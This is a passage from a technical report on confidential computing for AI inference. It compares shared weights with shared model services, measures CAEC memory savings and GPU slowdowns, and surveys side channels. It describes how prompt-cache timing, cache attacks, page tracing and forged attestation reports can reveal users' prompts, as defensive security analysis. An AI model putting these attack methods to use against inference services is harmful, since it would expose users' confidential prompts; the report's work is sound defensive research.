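Revocation is also harder across hosts. B's server would have to clear its cached translations and any cached data from the region, and it might fail to respond. The memory device must therefore be able to block B's server on its own. It must also prevent a host from restoring old data, because encryption alone doesn't show whether a page is current.

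Even with these changes, a shared pool would be a poor place to keep model weights that a processor reads constantly. A fast CXL link carries roughly 64 GB per second in each direction, so reading a 16 GB model once takes about a quarter of a second. A typical language model needs nearly all its weights for each step of text generation, so the link would limit it to about four steps per second. Separate local copies would use more memory but be much faster to read.

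## Sharing model weights and context

The two inference services could share one copy of the weights, or they could share one running model that both call. The main difference is which machines can copy the weights. A machine that can read a page can also copy it, and revoking its access later doesn't delete the copy.

### Shared weights or a shared service

Each company runs the model in its own CVM, using the shared copy of the weights. Company B's prompts stay in machine B, and company B chooses its own inference software. This arrangement suits two companies that both hold a license, since B gains nothing by copying weights it already has.

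In a shared service, one CVM holds the weights and the others send it prompts, as the agent and the model do in the running example. This arrangement suits an owner who wants to earn money from the weights without letting anyone else have them. However, the service reads all of the callers' prompts, so the callers have to examine its code or limit where it can send data.

Companies already sell services like this. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted model whose prompts and answers should be unreadable to the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself. NVIDIA proposes a similar arrangement for models run on a customer's premises. The model's provider keeps control of the weights, and the customer controls which data go in and out.

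| | Shared weights | Shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights | Every machine that maps them | Only the service's machine |
| Who reads company B's prompts | Company B's machine | The service's machine |
| Who chooses the inference software | Each company | The service's operator |
| Available between separate CVMs today | No | Yes |

A service also uses the hardware more efficiently because it can read the model's weights once for a whole batch of requests from different customers. A typical model needs nearly all its weights to generate each token (a word or part of a word). Two machines sharing one copy would each have to read it separately for their own requests.

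A caller can still try to steal a model offered as a service by reconstructing it from its answers. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) includes defenses against such extraction among the model owner's requirements. It also describes how an owner can load weights into a CVM without revealing them to the cloud provider. The owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key management service releases the key only to a CVM that passes attestation.

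Shared memory complicates this check. Once A has the weights, A's software controls which other machines may map them, and the key service receives no information about B. In CAEC, companies A and B check each other, but the model's owner may be a third company that takes no part in these checks. That owner should release the key only to software that limits sharing to an approved list of machines or doesn't share the weights at all.

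Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source code of the program that handles the weights and confirm that the running program matches it. The program only has to load and run a model, so it can be used for many models and seldom needs to change. Two licensees could both use such a program, which would make it much easier for each to approve the other's machine. For weights whose theft would be especially dangerous, their report cites a RAND study that recommends auditing the code for leaks and keeping the encryption key inside the protected environment. Every machine that maps the weights adds code to that audit, so a single service is the better choice for such weights.

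### How much memory CAEC saved

Abdollahi and colleagues tested shared weights with four small models. They first gave each realm its own copy, then let one realm provide the weights to one or two others. In each case they looked for the least memory the realms needed to answer ten typical prompts without stalling or running out of it.

| Model | Model size | One realm without sharing | Provider | Each consumer | Saving with two realms | Saving with three |
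|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 177 MB | 480 MB | 490 MB | 310 MB | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 437 MB | 1,000 MB | 1,010 MB | 570 MB | 21% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 773 MB | 1,125 MB | 1,210 MB | 430 MB | 27% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,921 MB | 2,600 MB | 2,730 MB | 800 MB | 32% | 44% |

Each consumer's memory use fell by 90% to 98% of the model's size, about what one would expect if the only saving came from not storing the weights. The provider needed 10 to 130 MB more than before.

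The same figures give an estimate for larger groups. Let B be the memory of one realm without sharing, P the provider's memory and C each consumer's. Without sharing, N realms need N × B. With sharing, they need P for the provider and C for each of the other N − 1 realms, so:

saving = 1 − (P + (N − 1)C) ÷ (N × B)

For Llama-3.2-3B with two realms:

1 − (2,730 + 800) ÷ (2 × 2,600) ≈ 32%

The paper reports 32.3% for this case, but its memory figures work out to 32.1%. Ten realms would save 62%. As N grows, the provider's share of the total approaches zero and the saving approaches 1 − C ÷ B, or 69%. The remaining 31% is memory that each realm needs for itself, including a 43 MB kernel and a 233 MB file system. For GPT-2, the limit is only 35%, because the model is small compared with the rest of the realm's memory.

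Larger models save more, up to a point. If the weights take up W and the rest of each realm takes up R, the saving is roughly:

(N − 1)W ÷ (N(W + R))

Two realms that each hold a 16 GB model and 0.8 GB of other data would use about 48% less memory if they shared the model. They can never save more than half, because one copy has to remain.

In a separate test with GPT-2, sharing did not slow the model down. The average inference time was 13.4 seconds whether the weights were in the realm's private memory or in a shared region. This evidence is limited, since the test covered ten prompts to the smallest model, on the development board without memory-protection hardware. However, once a shared page is mapped, the processor reads it in the same way as a private one, so there is no obvious reason for a larger model to behave differently.

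### Why a GPU changes the problem

All of these tests ran the model on the main processor. Most production services run large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. The weights pass through the host's memory to reach the GPU, but inference uses the copy in the GPU's memory. If A and B each have a GPU, both could load the weights from one shared region of the host's memory, but each GPU would still hold a full copy.

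NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its H100 GPU, from the generation called Hopper. It publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. A CVM on an AMD or Intel server gets a confidential GPU roughly like this:

1. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the CVM. A security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before starting it.
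2. The driver inside the CVM and a processor on the GPU agree on a secret, using a standard protocol for authenticating devices called SPDM. They derive session keys from it for the commands and data that pass between them.
3. The GPU creates a protected region in its memory, which the host cannot read.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report. The signing key traces back to an identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacturing.
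5. Software in the CVM checks the report and marks the GPU as ready. Until then, the driver accepts no work.

Step 5 depends on the CVM's software, because a user can also set the ready mark by hand. A company that attests its partner's CVM should therefore confirm that the measured software checks the GPU.

It can also ask for a report that covers both processors. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) put the GPU's report into the user-data field of the CVM's own signed report, which gives the verifier one piece of evidence that ties the GPUs to that CVM. Their system repeats the check about every 72 minutes and stops sending work to a machine that fails.

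The driver sends data to the GPU by writing encrypted blocks to a bounce buffer. Inside the GPU, the data are unencrypted. On the H100, access controls keep the host out of the protected region, and the threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 has its memory outside the package and encrypts the data it stores there.

### Trusted device attachment

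A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), removes the need to pass data through host-visible memory. AMD supports it with SEV-TIO and Intel with TDX Connect, while Arm plans a device-assignment feature for the next version of CCA.

Under TDISP, the CVM has the device lock its configuration, then checks the device's identity, firmware and settings. If the CVM accepts them, the processor lets the device read and write the CVM's private memory, and hardware encrypts the traffic on the link between the processor and the device. The driver no longer has to encrypt each block in software. If the host changes the locked configuration, the device leaves its trusted state and loses access to the private memory.

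TDISP would make using a GPU faster, but it would not by itself let two CVMs share one, because it assigns each device interface to a single CVM. A GPU could offer several interfaces, but it would still need its own rules for which interfaces can access which parts of its memory, much as the RMM needed new rules for realms.

The standard is also not yet practical for most GPU customers. Yin and Wang (2026) list it as future work in *The Serialized Bridge* and write that production services have to rely on software improvements until it reaches mainstream systems.

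### Whether several CVMs can share one GPU

On the NVIDIA GPUs that these sources cover, two CVMs can't share a copy of the weights in GPU memory. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), several CVMs can run on one host, each with its own GPU. In another mode, a single CVM gets all eight Hopper GPUs in a server. According to an operations guide by NVIDIA (2025), software can't pass references to GPU memory outside the trusted boundary, so A can't give B access to a region of that memory.

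NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether a GPU can be split in confidential mode. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory. NVIDIA's product page says that Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, isolate these parts with confidential computing. But the operations guide lists MIG as unsupported in confidential mode, and so does a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *MIG + Confidential Computing*. The guide is the better source for what works because it is specifically about running the feature. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists support on the newer Rubin platform, so a buyer should ask whether the limit still applies there. Even where MIG is supported, it divides memory between users, so each part would need its own copy of the weights.

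A also can't hand its GPU to B with the weights still loaded, because starting a new session with the GPU requires a reset that erases its memory.

Larger groups of GPUs are more flexible. Yin and Wang divided a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight, and ran two CVMs at once with two GPUs each. Each CVM saw only its own GPUs, and data moved between the two GPUs of a group at 510 GB per second. But host software sets up the network that connects the GPUs, and a CVM can't use attestation to verify that software or the routes it sets. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 of its confidential container software, however, required all of a host's GPUs to go to one CVM whenever a CVM used more than one.

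Programs inside the same CVM can share weights on a GPU. According to NVIDIA's guide, a process can still use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, to open another process's GPU memory when the CVM has a single GPU. The two inference services could share weights this way if they ran as compartments of one CVM, but both would have to trust its kernel and GPU driver. NVIDIA's tool for running several processes efficiently on one GPU is also unavailable in confidential mode.

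Because of this limit, the second copy of the weights matters less than the need for a second GPU. A 16 GB model takes up less than 9% of the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200 GPU. If company B wants its own CVM, it also needs its own GPU, which costs far more than 16 GB of memory. A shared service needs only one GPU, and the other CVMs can reach it through an encrypted buffer, which adds a few microseconds per prompt.

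### How much slower a confidential GPU is

Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic, but it slows data transfers to the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed, while transfers from the CVM to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarizes earlier studies of the H100, which also attributed much of the slowdown to transfers between the main processor and the GPU.

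The total cost depends heavily on the software:

| Source and hardware | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | One GPU, common serving software as shipped | 35–39% |
| | One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| | Four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| | Eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Few requests, GPU often idle | 1% |
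| | Dense models, default settings | 13–14% |
| | Mixture-of-experts models, default settings | 25–28% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token, while a dense model uses them all.)

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each GPU command, because the driver has to send it over an encrypted channel. Generating one token can take nearly 200 commands. In a small test program, confidential mode made a step like this 2.4 times slower. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one command, the slowdown shrank to 4%.

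Yin and Wang already used recorded commands and still lost up to 26% in one test. They traced that loss to small copies between the CVM and the GPU. Serving software normally starts several copies at once and prepares the next step while they run, but in confidential mode the copies run one at a time. With a dense model, turning this overlap off cut the slowdown from 21% to 9%. Nearly all of the remaining slowdown came from working without overlap, which slows a normal virtual machine too.

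Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Still, the teams agree on the cause, and the large losses they measured came from default settings. A company that sets up its software carefully can probably expect inference to slow by a few percent, but it could lose a quarter of its capacity or more if it just installs standard software and turns on confidential mode.

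Settings also affect how long the weights take to load. GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 GB, took 287 seconds to load with the default method. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds, mainly by running eight transfers in separate GPU contexts, so that they didn't have to wait for one another as ordinary parallel copies do. A company that keeps one shared service running rarely has to load the weights, but one that starts a new CVM for each customer has to load them every time.

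### How large the context is

A language model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on. For each token it processes, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head, and each number normally takes two bytes. One token therefore needs:

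2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 114,688 bytes = 112 KB

The KV cache for a context of 8,192 tokens, roughly the length of a long report, takes up 896 MB. At about 17,500 tokens, the cache is as large as the compressed weights in CAEC's test. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and a cache for that many would need 14 GB.

Each realm normally has its own context, which reduces the benefit of sharing weights. Adding 896 MB to B, P and C in the memory formula lowers the saving from 32% to 24% for two realms, and from 62% to 46% for ten. CAEC's test used separate prompts without a continuing conversation, so it provides little evidence about services whose users have long conversations.

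Some context is the same for many users, such as the instructions a company puts before every prompt or a manual that hundreds of customers ask about. Sharing the KV cache for that text would save memory and processing time.

### Why context is harder to share than weights

The user's text is easy to recover from the KV cache. In the first layer of a model like Llama, a token's key depends only on the token and its position. Anyone with the weights can compute that key for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and see which one matches. Repeating this for each position recovers the whole text. Both inference services have the weights, so a partner allowed to read the KV cache can in effect read the prompt.

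The cache also grows by 112 KB with each new token, spread over the 28 layers, while the size of a CAEC region is fixed when the provider creates it. The provider could reserve a large region in advance and leave much of it empty, or create more regions as the text gets longer. Creating a region for every conversation would be slow, because mapping the 229,376 pages of an 896 MB cache takes about 2.4 seconds at the 10.4 microseconds per page that Abdollahi and colleagues measured on their board.

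The model never changes the entries for text it has already read, so the entries for a beginning that users share can go into a read-only region, with those for each user's later tokens in private memory. CAEC shares whole 4 KB pages, and one token's keys for one layer take up only 2 KB, so the provider should start the private entries on a new page.

One machine can reuse another's cache only up to the first word where their texts differ, because in the deeper layers each entry depends on all the text before it. Both machines also need the same weights, number format and memory layout.

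A KV cache is also harder to check than weights. Company B can compare the weights with a published hash, but nobody publishes a hash for a KV cache that A has just computed. If A computed the cache from a different text, B's model would base its answers on that text. B could recompute the cache to check it, but sharing it would then save only memory, not time.

On GPUs, the cache is in GPU memory, so separate CVMs can't share it at all. A could send B a copy. For the 8,192 tokens, using the transfer speeds from Yin and Wang's B300 and the AES-GCM speed that Sommer and colleagues measured, this takes:

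- 78 milliseconds to move the cache out of A's GPU
- 223 milliseconds to encrypt it for the host-visible buffer
- 223 milliseconds for B to decrypt it
- 83 milliseconds to move it into B's GPU

The four steps of the transfer take about 0.6 seconds in total. B could instead process the text with its own model, which takes roughly 64 trillion arithmetic operations for this model and context. At a third of the speed that Yin and Wang measured for matrix multiplication, that is about 0.12 seconds. Even if A and B overlapped all four steps, encrypting on a single core would make the transfer slower than reprocessing the text, so B should reprocess it when the model is small. More cores or a faster cipher would narrow the gap, and larger models need more computation per token, so the transfer could be faster for them.

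Moving a cache between a CVM and its own GPU is also slow in confidential mode. Services do this to free GPU memory while a user is away. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, restoring such caches raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlapping copies reduced it to 413 milliseconds.

### How a shared cache reveals prompts

Reusing the KV cache is much easier inside a shared service, because one CVM already holds every user's context. Many services keep the caches of recent prompts and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text. The service doesn't have to process that text again, so the first token arrives sooner.

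Another customer can measure this difference. Suppose a user has sent a prompt that begins "My employee number is 4471". An attacker sends the same opening with different numbers and times the answers. An unusually fast answer suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to access the victim's memory. The hypervisor's operator can do the same by signing up as a customer.

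The danger is greatest when the attacker can guess one token at a time. If a secret has ten tokens, with 1,000 plausible choices for each, guessing it all at once could take 1,000¹⁰ attempts, but confirming each token before moving on takes at most 10,000. Much serving software reuses the cache only in blocks, often of 16 tokens, so the attacker has to guess an entire block correctly to see any effect. That protects a random password well, but it doesn't protect a single unknown number in a standard form if the attacker knows the other words.

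The attack has practical limits. Network delays can hide small timing differences, and the cache stores each guess, so the attacker can't simply repeat a guess and average the timings. The victim's entry may also disappear before the attacker finds it.

Researchers have nevertheless shown that the problem is real. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used statistical tests of response times on commercial services and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. The audit did not recover anyone's prompt, and providers may have changed their systems since. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, reconstructed prompts piece by piece. The server they attacked gave priority to requests with a longer cached beginning, so they used the order in which it answered competing requests. That order is less sensitive to network delays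 than response times are.

The safest defense is a separate cache for each customer. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, supports this with a "salt", a value that it mixes into the identifiers of cached blocks. Requests with different salts never share cached blocks, even if their text is identical. The salt has to be secret or set by the service. Otherwise, an attacker could send the victim's salt. A service for CVMs could derive the salt from each caller's attested identity.

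Keeping a separate cache for each customer loses the memory saved by sharing common text. If 100 customers ask about the same 8,192-token manual, the service needs about 90 GB for their caches instead of 0.9 GB. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes detecting sensitive text and sharing only the rest, which would keep part of the saving. However, the detector may miss confidential sentences that look ordinary. It seems safer for the operator to list the texts that are public, such as the manual, and share only their caches.

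A service could also delay answers that use the cache so that they take as long as answers that don't. The service would still save computation, but users would lose the faster response, and the delay would also have to hide the order of the answers.

Rules for saving caches need the same care. Yin and Wang got much faster responses by copying a block to the CVM's memory only after two requests had used it. If customers share the cache, this rule could leak information, because an attacker who sends a text once and finds that its block was saved can tell that somebody else sent the same text. Counting each customer's requests separately would prevent this.

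Customers of a confidential service can check all of these rules without trusting the operator. If the cache settings are part of the measured software, attestation covers them, and a company that has read the code can refuse to send prompts to a service that shares its cache.

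## Testing whether the shared memory leaks

A shared region can pass every ownership check and still leak. Page tables and encryption keys control which machines can read the data, but the machines on a host also share caches, memory modules and firmware. An attacker can use these to infer what a machine is doing or to get around the ownership checks. The attacker may be the partner machine, the host, or someone who can open the server.

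Nearly all published tests used machines that share no private pages. Most of the results still apply to a shared region, since it is private memory that more than one machine can read.

### What a partner can learn from the cache

A processor keeps recently used memory in its caches, in 64-byte lines. Reading a line from a cache is much faster than reading it from the memory chips. If A and B share page X, they also use the same cached lines. A can clear a line from the cache, wait, and then time its own read of that line. A fast read means B used the line while A waited, so A learns which parts of the region B reads.

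Researchers call this attack Flush+Reload. In the 2010s they used it against ordinary virtual machines whose hypervisors merged identical pages to save memory. An attacker with the same cryptographic library as the victim could see which parts of the library the victim used, and from that work out the victim's secret key. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack requires shared memory. Separate CVMs therefore avoid it, but confidential shared memory makes it possible again.

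Nobody seems to have published a test of Flush+Reload between two CVMs. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest result, a related attack from the host against private memory on Intel's TDX, without any shared pages. The attack recovered the whole key from a table-based AES program after 8,986 encryptions. Cache timing on current servers is therefore precise enough to reveal secrets, and a shared page would probably make the attack easier. A company could test what a partner sees by running two programs in one CVM, where they can already share a page.

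### When shared weights reveal a prompt

A dense model reads nearly all its weights for every token, whatever the text. A can therefore use most of the shared region to learn when B's model is running and how fast, but not what B's customers are asking.

The exception is the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up only the rows for the tokens it processes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 16 GB model, each row has 4,096 two-byte numbers and takes up 8 KB, or 128 cache lines. If A sees which row B reads, A knows the token. A can learn the model's answer the same way, because the model looks up each token it generates before producing the next.

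Reading the rest of the weights soon pushes a row out of the cache, which makes the attack harder. If A checks one line in each of the roughly 128,000 rows, at about 100 nanoseconds per check, one pass takes 13 milliseconds, and many rows will have entered and left the cache by then. But A could check only 300 rows, such as those for parts of disease names, and finish a pass in 0.03 milliseconds.

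Each machine can prevent this by keeping its own private copy of the table:

128,256 rows × 8 KB ≈ 1.05 GB

The two companies would still share about 15 of the 16 GB. I would do this whenever the partner must not learn the prompts.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to protect, because which experts the model uses depends on the input, and the experts make up most of the weights. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, uses 4 of 128 experts in each layer. That allows about 10.7 million combinations, so each token leaks at most roughly 23 bits per layer. The actual leak is smaller because some combinations are much more common than others, and how much text an attacker could reconstruct from them on a CVM remains untested. Each expert takes up megabytes, so A can detect its use by checking just a few lines. Processing many customers' requests together gives some protection because it mixes their expert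 choices. Without that mixing, two companies that want to hide prompts from each other shouldn't share the experts' weights.

If the model runs on a GPU, these lookups happen in the GPU's memory, and the main processor's cache reveals nothing about them. But the program that splits text into tokens usually still runs on the main processor.

### Why read-only access still lets a partner send data

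Writable pages have another timing channel. When B writes to a line that A has cached, the processor invalidates A's copy, which slows A's next access. Ramkrishnan and colleagues note that any cache that supports this kind of sharing leaks this information. The leak hardly matters for prompts and answers, because the partner receives the message anyway.

It matters more if an owner relies on a page to carry data in one direction only. If B has read-only access to A's page, B can still send A a secret by reading some lines and not others. A can tell which lines B read by timing accesses to them. A policy like the one for MICA's video service, where each stage may write only to the next, therefore can't fully stop two dishonest neighboring stages from passing data backward.

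Ramkrishnan and colleagues propose a cache that would close most of these channels, though no processor has one yet. It stores shared data once but keeps a separate record of what each machine has cached. If a line is in the cache only because the partner used it, the cache delays the response so that it takes as long as a read from memory. In a simulator, attackers did no better than random guessing. The design needs 2.8% more memory in the last-level cache, and programs that did almost nothing but write to shared data ran up to 23% slower.

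### What the host can learn from encrypted memory

AMD's memory encryption turns the same data at the same physical address into the same encrypted bytes. A host that can read those bytes can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier value. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several attacks that recovered confidential data from such patterns, including one on the inputs of neural networks. AMD warns that someone monitoring the wires between the processor and the memory modules could use the same patterns.

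Shared weights reveal little this way because they don't change. A buffer that two machines reuse for prompts is more exposed, since a repeated prompt would produce the same encrypted bytes. Messages encrypted with AES-GCM don't have this problem, because each one uses a new nonce.

AMD's remedy is ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading the encrypted bytes. According to Kalra (2025), who wrote the Linux patch for it, the host then reads every byte as 0xff. The feature is available on processors with Zen 5 cores, but not on the Milan and Genoa generations. The host has to turn it on, and Asad and colleagues explain that a guest can refuse to run without it. An owner should use that option rather than rely on the provider's promise that the feature is on. Intel's TDX also returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read protected memory.

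### What the host can learn from page faults and interrupts

The host decides when a CVM runs and which of its pages are available. By making pages temporarily unavailable, it can learn the order in which the CVM uses them. It can also interrupt the CVM after every instruction, which makes other measurements much more precise. Wilke showed in a doctoral thesis that this works on SEV-SNP and released software for it.

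Intel built a defense against such interruptions into the TDX Module, but *TDXdown* described a way around it and showed that the defense itself leaked the number of instructions a trust domain had run. Intel has since strengthened the defense, as the talk *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX* describes, but Rauscher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that TDX needed more protection.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for language models. The attack required control of the host's software, but no physical access and no help from the guest. It reconstructed a prompt from a single recording of which pages and cache lines a CVM used while splitting the prompt into tokens. The average similarity to the original text was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. A confidential GPU doesn't help, because the leak happens on the main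 processor before the model starts.

Hornetz and colleagues found that the attack worked on all three Intel server generations they tested, Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. They informed Intel and several AI companies in November 2025. Intel excludes such side channels from its threat model and leaves software developers to deal with them. The researchers therefore built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for any text, and consider the slowdown acceptable compared with the time the model takes. Anyone who runs a private model on a CVM should use something similar, whether or not the machine shares memory.

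AMD takes the same position as Intel. Its bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) responds to an open-source toolkit that measures side channels on SEV-SNP machines. AMD classifies all the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* gives a similar answer about the processor's cache and bandwidth monitoring. Another bulletin, *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack*, concerns the circuits that load data before a program requests it. Avoiding secret-dependent accesses is sound advice for cryptographic code, where developers have followed it for years, but it is hard to follow for a language model, which by design looks up its input in tables.

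The host can also send interrupts that a guest doesn't expect. Shen and Qin describe two attacks, Heckler and WeSee, that used such interrupts to misuse code in the guest's kernel. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes an optional SEV-SNP mode that limits the host to one kind of notification and lets the guest decide how to respond.

An Intel version of CAEC would inherit some of these leaks. CAEC hides the timing of messages from the host, but a host that can make shared pages unavailable could see when each machine next uses them.

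### Flaws in the firmware and processor

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results of a review of the TDX Module by Google and Intel. One flaw let a malicious hypervisor take over a trust domain completely. Four others let a hypervisor or another trust domain read the module's own confidential memory, so a partner machine could also have exploited those four. Intel fixed all five in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

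The review concentrated on features Intel had added since version 1.0, including live migration and TD partitioning. The changes since that version added 34,862 lines to the module. CAEC and MICA add far less code to Arm's firmware, but neither seems to have had an outside review of this kind.

AMD's processors have had serious flaws as well. Shen and Qin describe three recent attacks that a malicious host could carry out in software:

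- RMPocalypse (2025) gave the host control over the initial contents of the Reverse Map Table.
- Fabricked (2026) misdirected memory traffic while the system was starting up.
- StackWarp (2026) corrupted data or changed the course of programs inside a guest.

AMD has issued updates, which also raise the version number in the attestation report. A verifier that requires the latest version will therefore reject an unpatched machine, as long as nobody can forge the report.

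### How an attacker can forge a report on Milan

AMD designed its signing keys so that old firmware can't pretend to be new. Each chip has a secret root seed, and its startup code hashes that seed repeatedly. Writing H for the hash function and K₂₅₅ for the root seed, the chain is:

Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)

Firmware with version number i gets a key derived from Kᵢ. It can compute the values for older versions, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the value for a newer one. Anyone who learns the root seed can compute the values for all versions.

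Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which a cloud provider can do remotely. They first ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. Because the chip's fuses lacked write protection, they could then recover the seed and use it to sign valid reports for any firmware version.

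AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw that it had already disclosed. I don't find this convincing, because the hash chain is meant to keep a flaw in old firmware from endangering the reports of new firmware, and on Milan it doesn't. The faulty startup code is also part of the chip, so AMD can't replace it. AMD publishes separate root certificates for each generation, so a verifier can recognize Milan processors and should reject them if the data are valuable.

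### What a forged report does to sharing

An attacker with an extracted key can put any measurement in a report. A machine anywhere, even one that isn't a CVM, can then pass as B and receive the prompts that A sends over an encrypted channel, as in the diversion attack on attested TLS.

Confidential shared memory makes this slightly harder, because the firmware can map a region only into a machine on the same host. The attacker would have to start a spying machine there and forge a report that pairs B's measurement with the spying machine's identifier. A's owner would accept the identifier and pass it to A. A would then ask the firmware to share the region with the spying machine, and the firmware would correctly carry out the request.

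A forged report is therefore more dangerous for machines that share memory. It lets an attacker impersonate a new machine in either case, but it exposes A's existing data only if A shares memory, because A then gives the attacker access.

A's owner should check B's certificate and, for a shared region, that both reports come from the same computer. The owner can also limit the damage by accepting reports only from a list of known chips. These checks still depend on a trustworthy key, and the list doesn't help if the attacker has the key of A's own host.

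### Attacks by someone with physical access

Three recent attacks target the connection between the processor and its memory. Shen and Qin summarize all three, and Wilke, who worked on BadRAM, describes its effect on SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Access needed | What it achieved | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Change the data with which a memory module reports its size; in some cases, software can do this | Reached protected memory through a second address and forged SEV-SNP reports | AMD added a check at startup; Intel's TDX already had one |
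| Battering RAM | Put a cheap device between the processor and a DDR4 memory module | Created second addresses after startup, which the startup check can't detect | Outside the usual threat model |
| TEE.fail | Attach a probe to the wires of DDR5 memory | Extracted a key that certifies Intel TDX reports, and restored ciphertext attacks on AMD despite ciphertext hiding | Outside the usual threat model |

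The vendors' threat models exclude attacks like these, and Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion. The attacker needs physical access to the running machine and special equipment, and protecting against such an attacker costs far more than protecting against software attacks. They argue that the recent attacks confirm the vendors' decision, and that a customer can trust a cloud company to guard its hardware while distrusting its hypervisor.

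The objection is that the same company usually does both jobs. Customers use CVMs because they don't want to rely on that company's staff, including a technician with a cheap device. An attacker who wants a signing key can get one from any server with an accepted key, including one they bought, so they don't need access to the customer's server.

Excluding physical attacks seems reasonable to me when the attacker wants to read the memory of one particular machine, because locked doors and cameras make that difficult. It seems unreasonable when the attacker wants signing keys, because they can choose a server without those protections. An owner who accepts reports from any genuine processor is therefore relying on the physical security of every such processor.

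One answer is to verify the machine's location as well as its software, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to do. Hardware may also improve. AMD's overview of its EPYC 9006 processors lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among their new capabilities, but doesn't specify which attacks the mitigations stop.

### What the formal checks cover

Weerasena and colleagues built a model of SEV, including SEV-SNP, from AMD's public specifications. A solver searched the model for ways to violate 23 properties. All 14 confidentiality properties and all 7 integrity properties held. One of the two availability properties held, because the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor. The other failed, because a malicious hypervisor can indefinitely refuse to run a guest. AMD has never claimed that SEV prevents this. The checks took less than 37 seconds in total.

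The model assumes that a trusted provider has set up the platform correctly, and it leaves out the low-level workings of the processor. It therefore can't detect leaks through cache timing or page-fault patterns, or mistakes in AMD's actual firmware or chips. The attack on Milan exploited such mistakes, so a processor can satisfy all 21 confidentiality and integrity properties in the model and still leak its root seed.

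Two of the properties would also have to change before AMD could support shared regions. One forbids a machine to decrypt memory that belongs to another machine's ASID, and the other lets only one guest use each page. A design with a key for each region would need a new rule that only members that have agreed to a region can use it, and someone would have to check that the design enforces this rule.

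Arm's RMM needs the same kind of work, because the existing formal models of CCA don't include confidential shared memory. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest extending those models and building on the work behind Cerberus. MICA's Alloy model checks only policies, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### An acceptance list

The tests below cover both arrangements. The tests for messages, reports and tokenization work on AMD and Intel servers today, but the tests for permissions and revocation need firmware like CAEC's. TDXRay can record page use on Intel processors, and SNPeek can do the same on AMD processors.

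The test of cache timing needs some statistics. B processes one of two prompts of equal length, chosen at random, and A guesses which one from its timings. Over 1,000 rounds, pure guessing gives about 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16

More than 550 correct answers would be very unlikely by chance and should count as a leak. A passing result rules out only leaks through the method that A tried, so the owners should repeat the test when researchers publish a better method. They should also run the whole list again after every firmware update.

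| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
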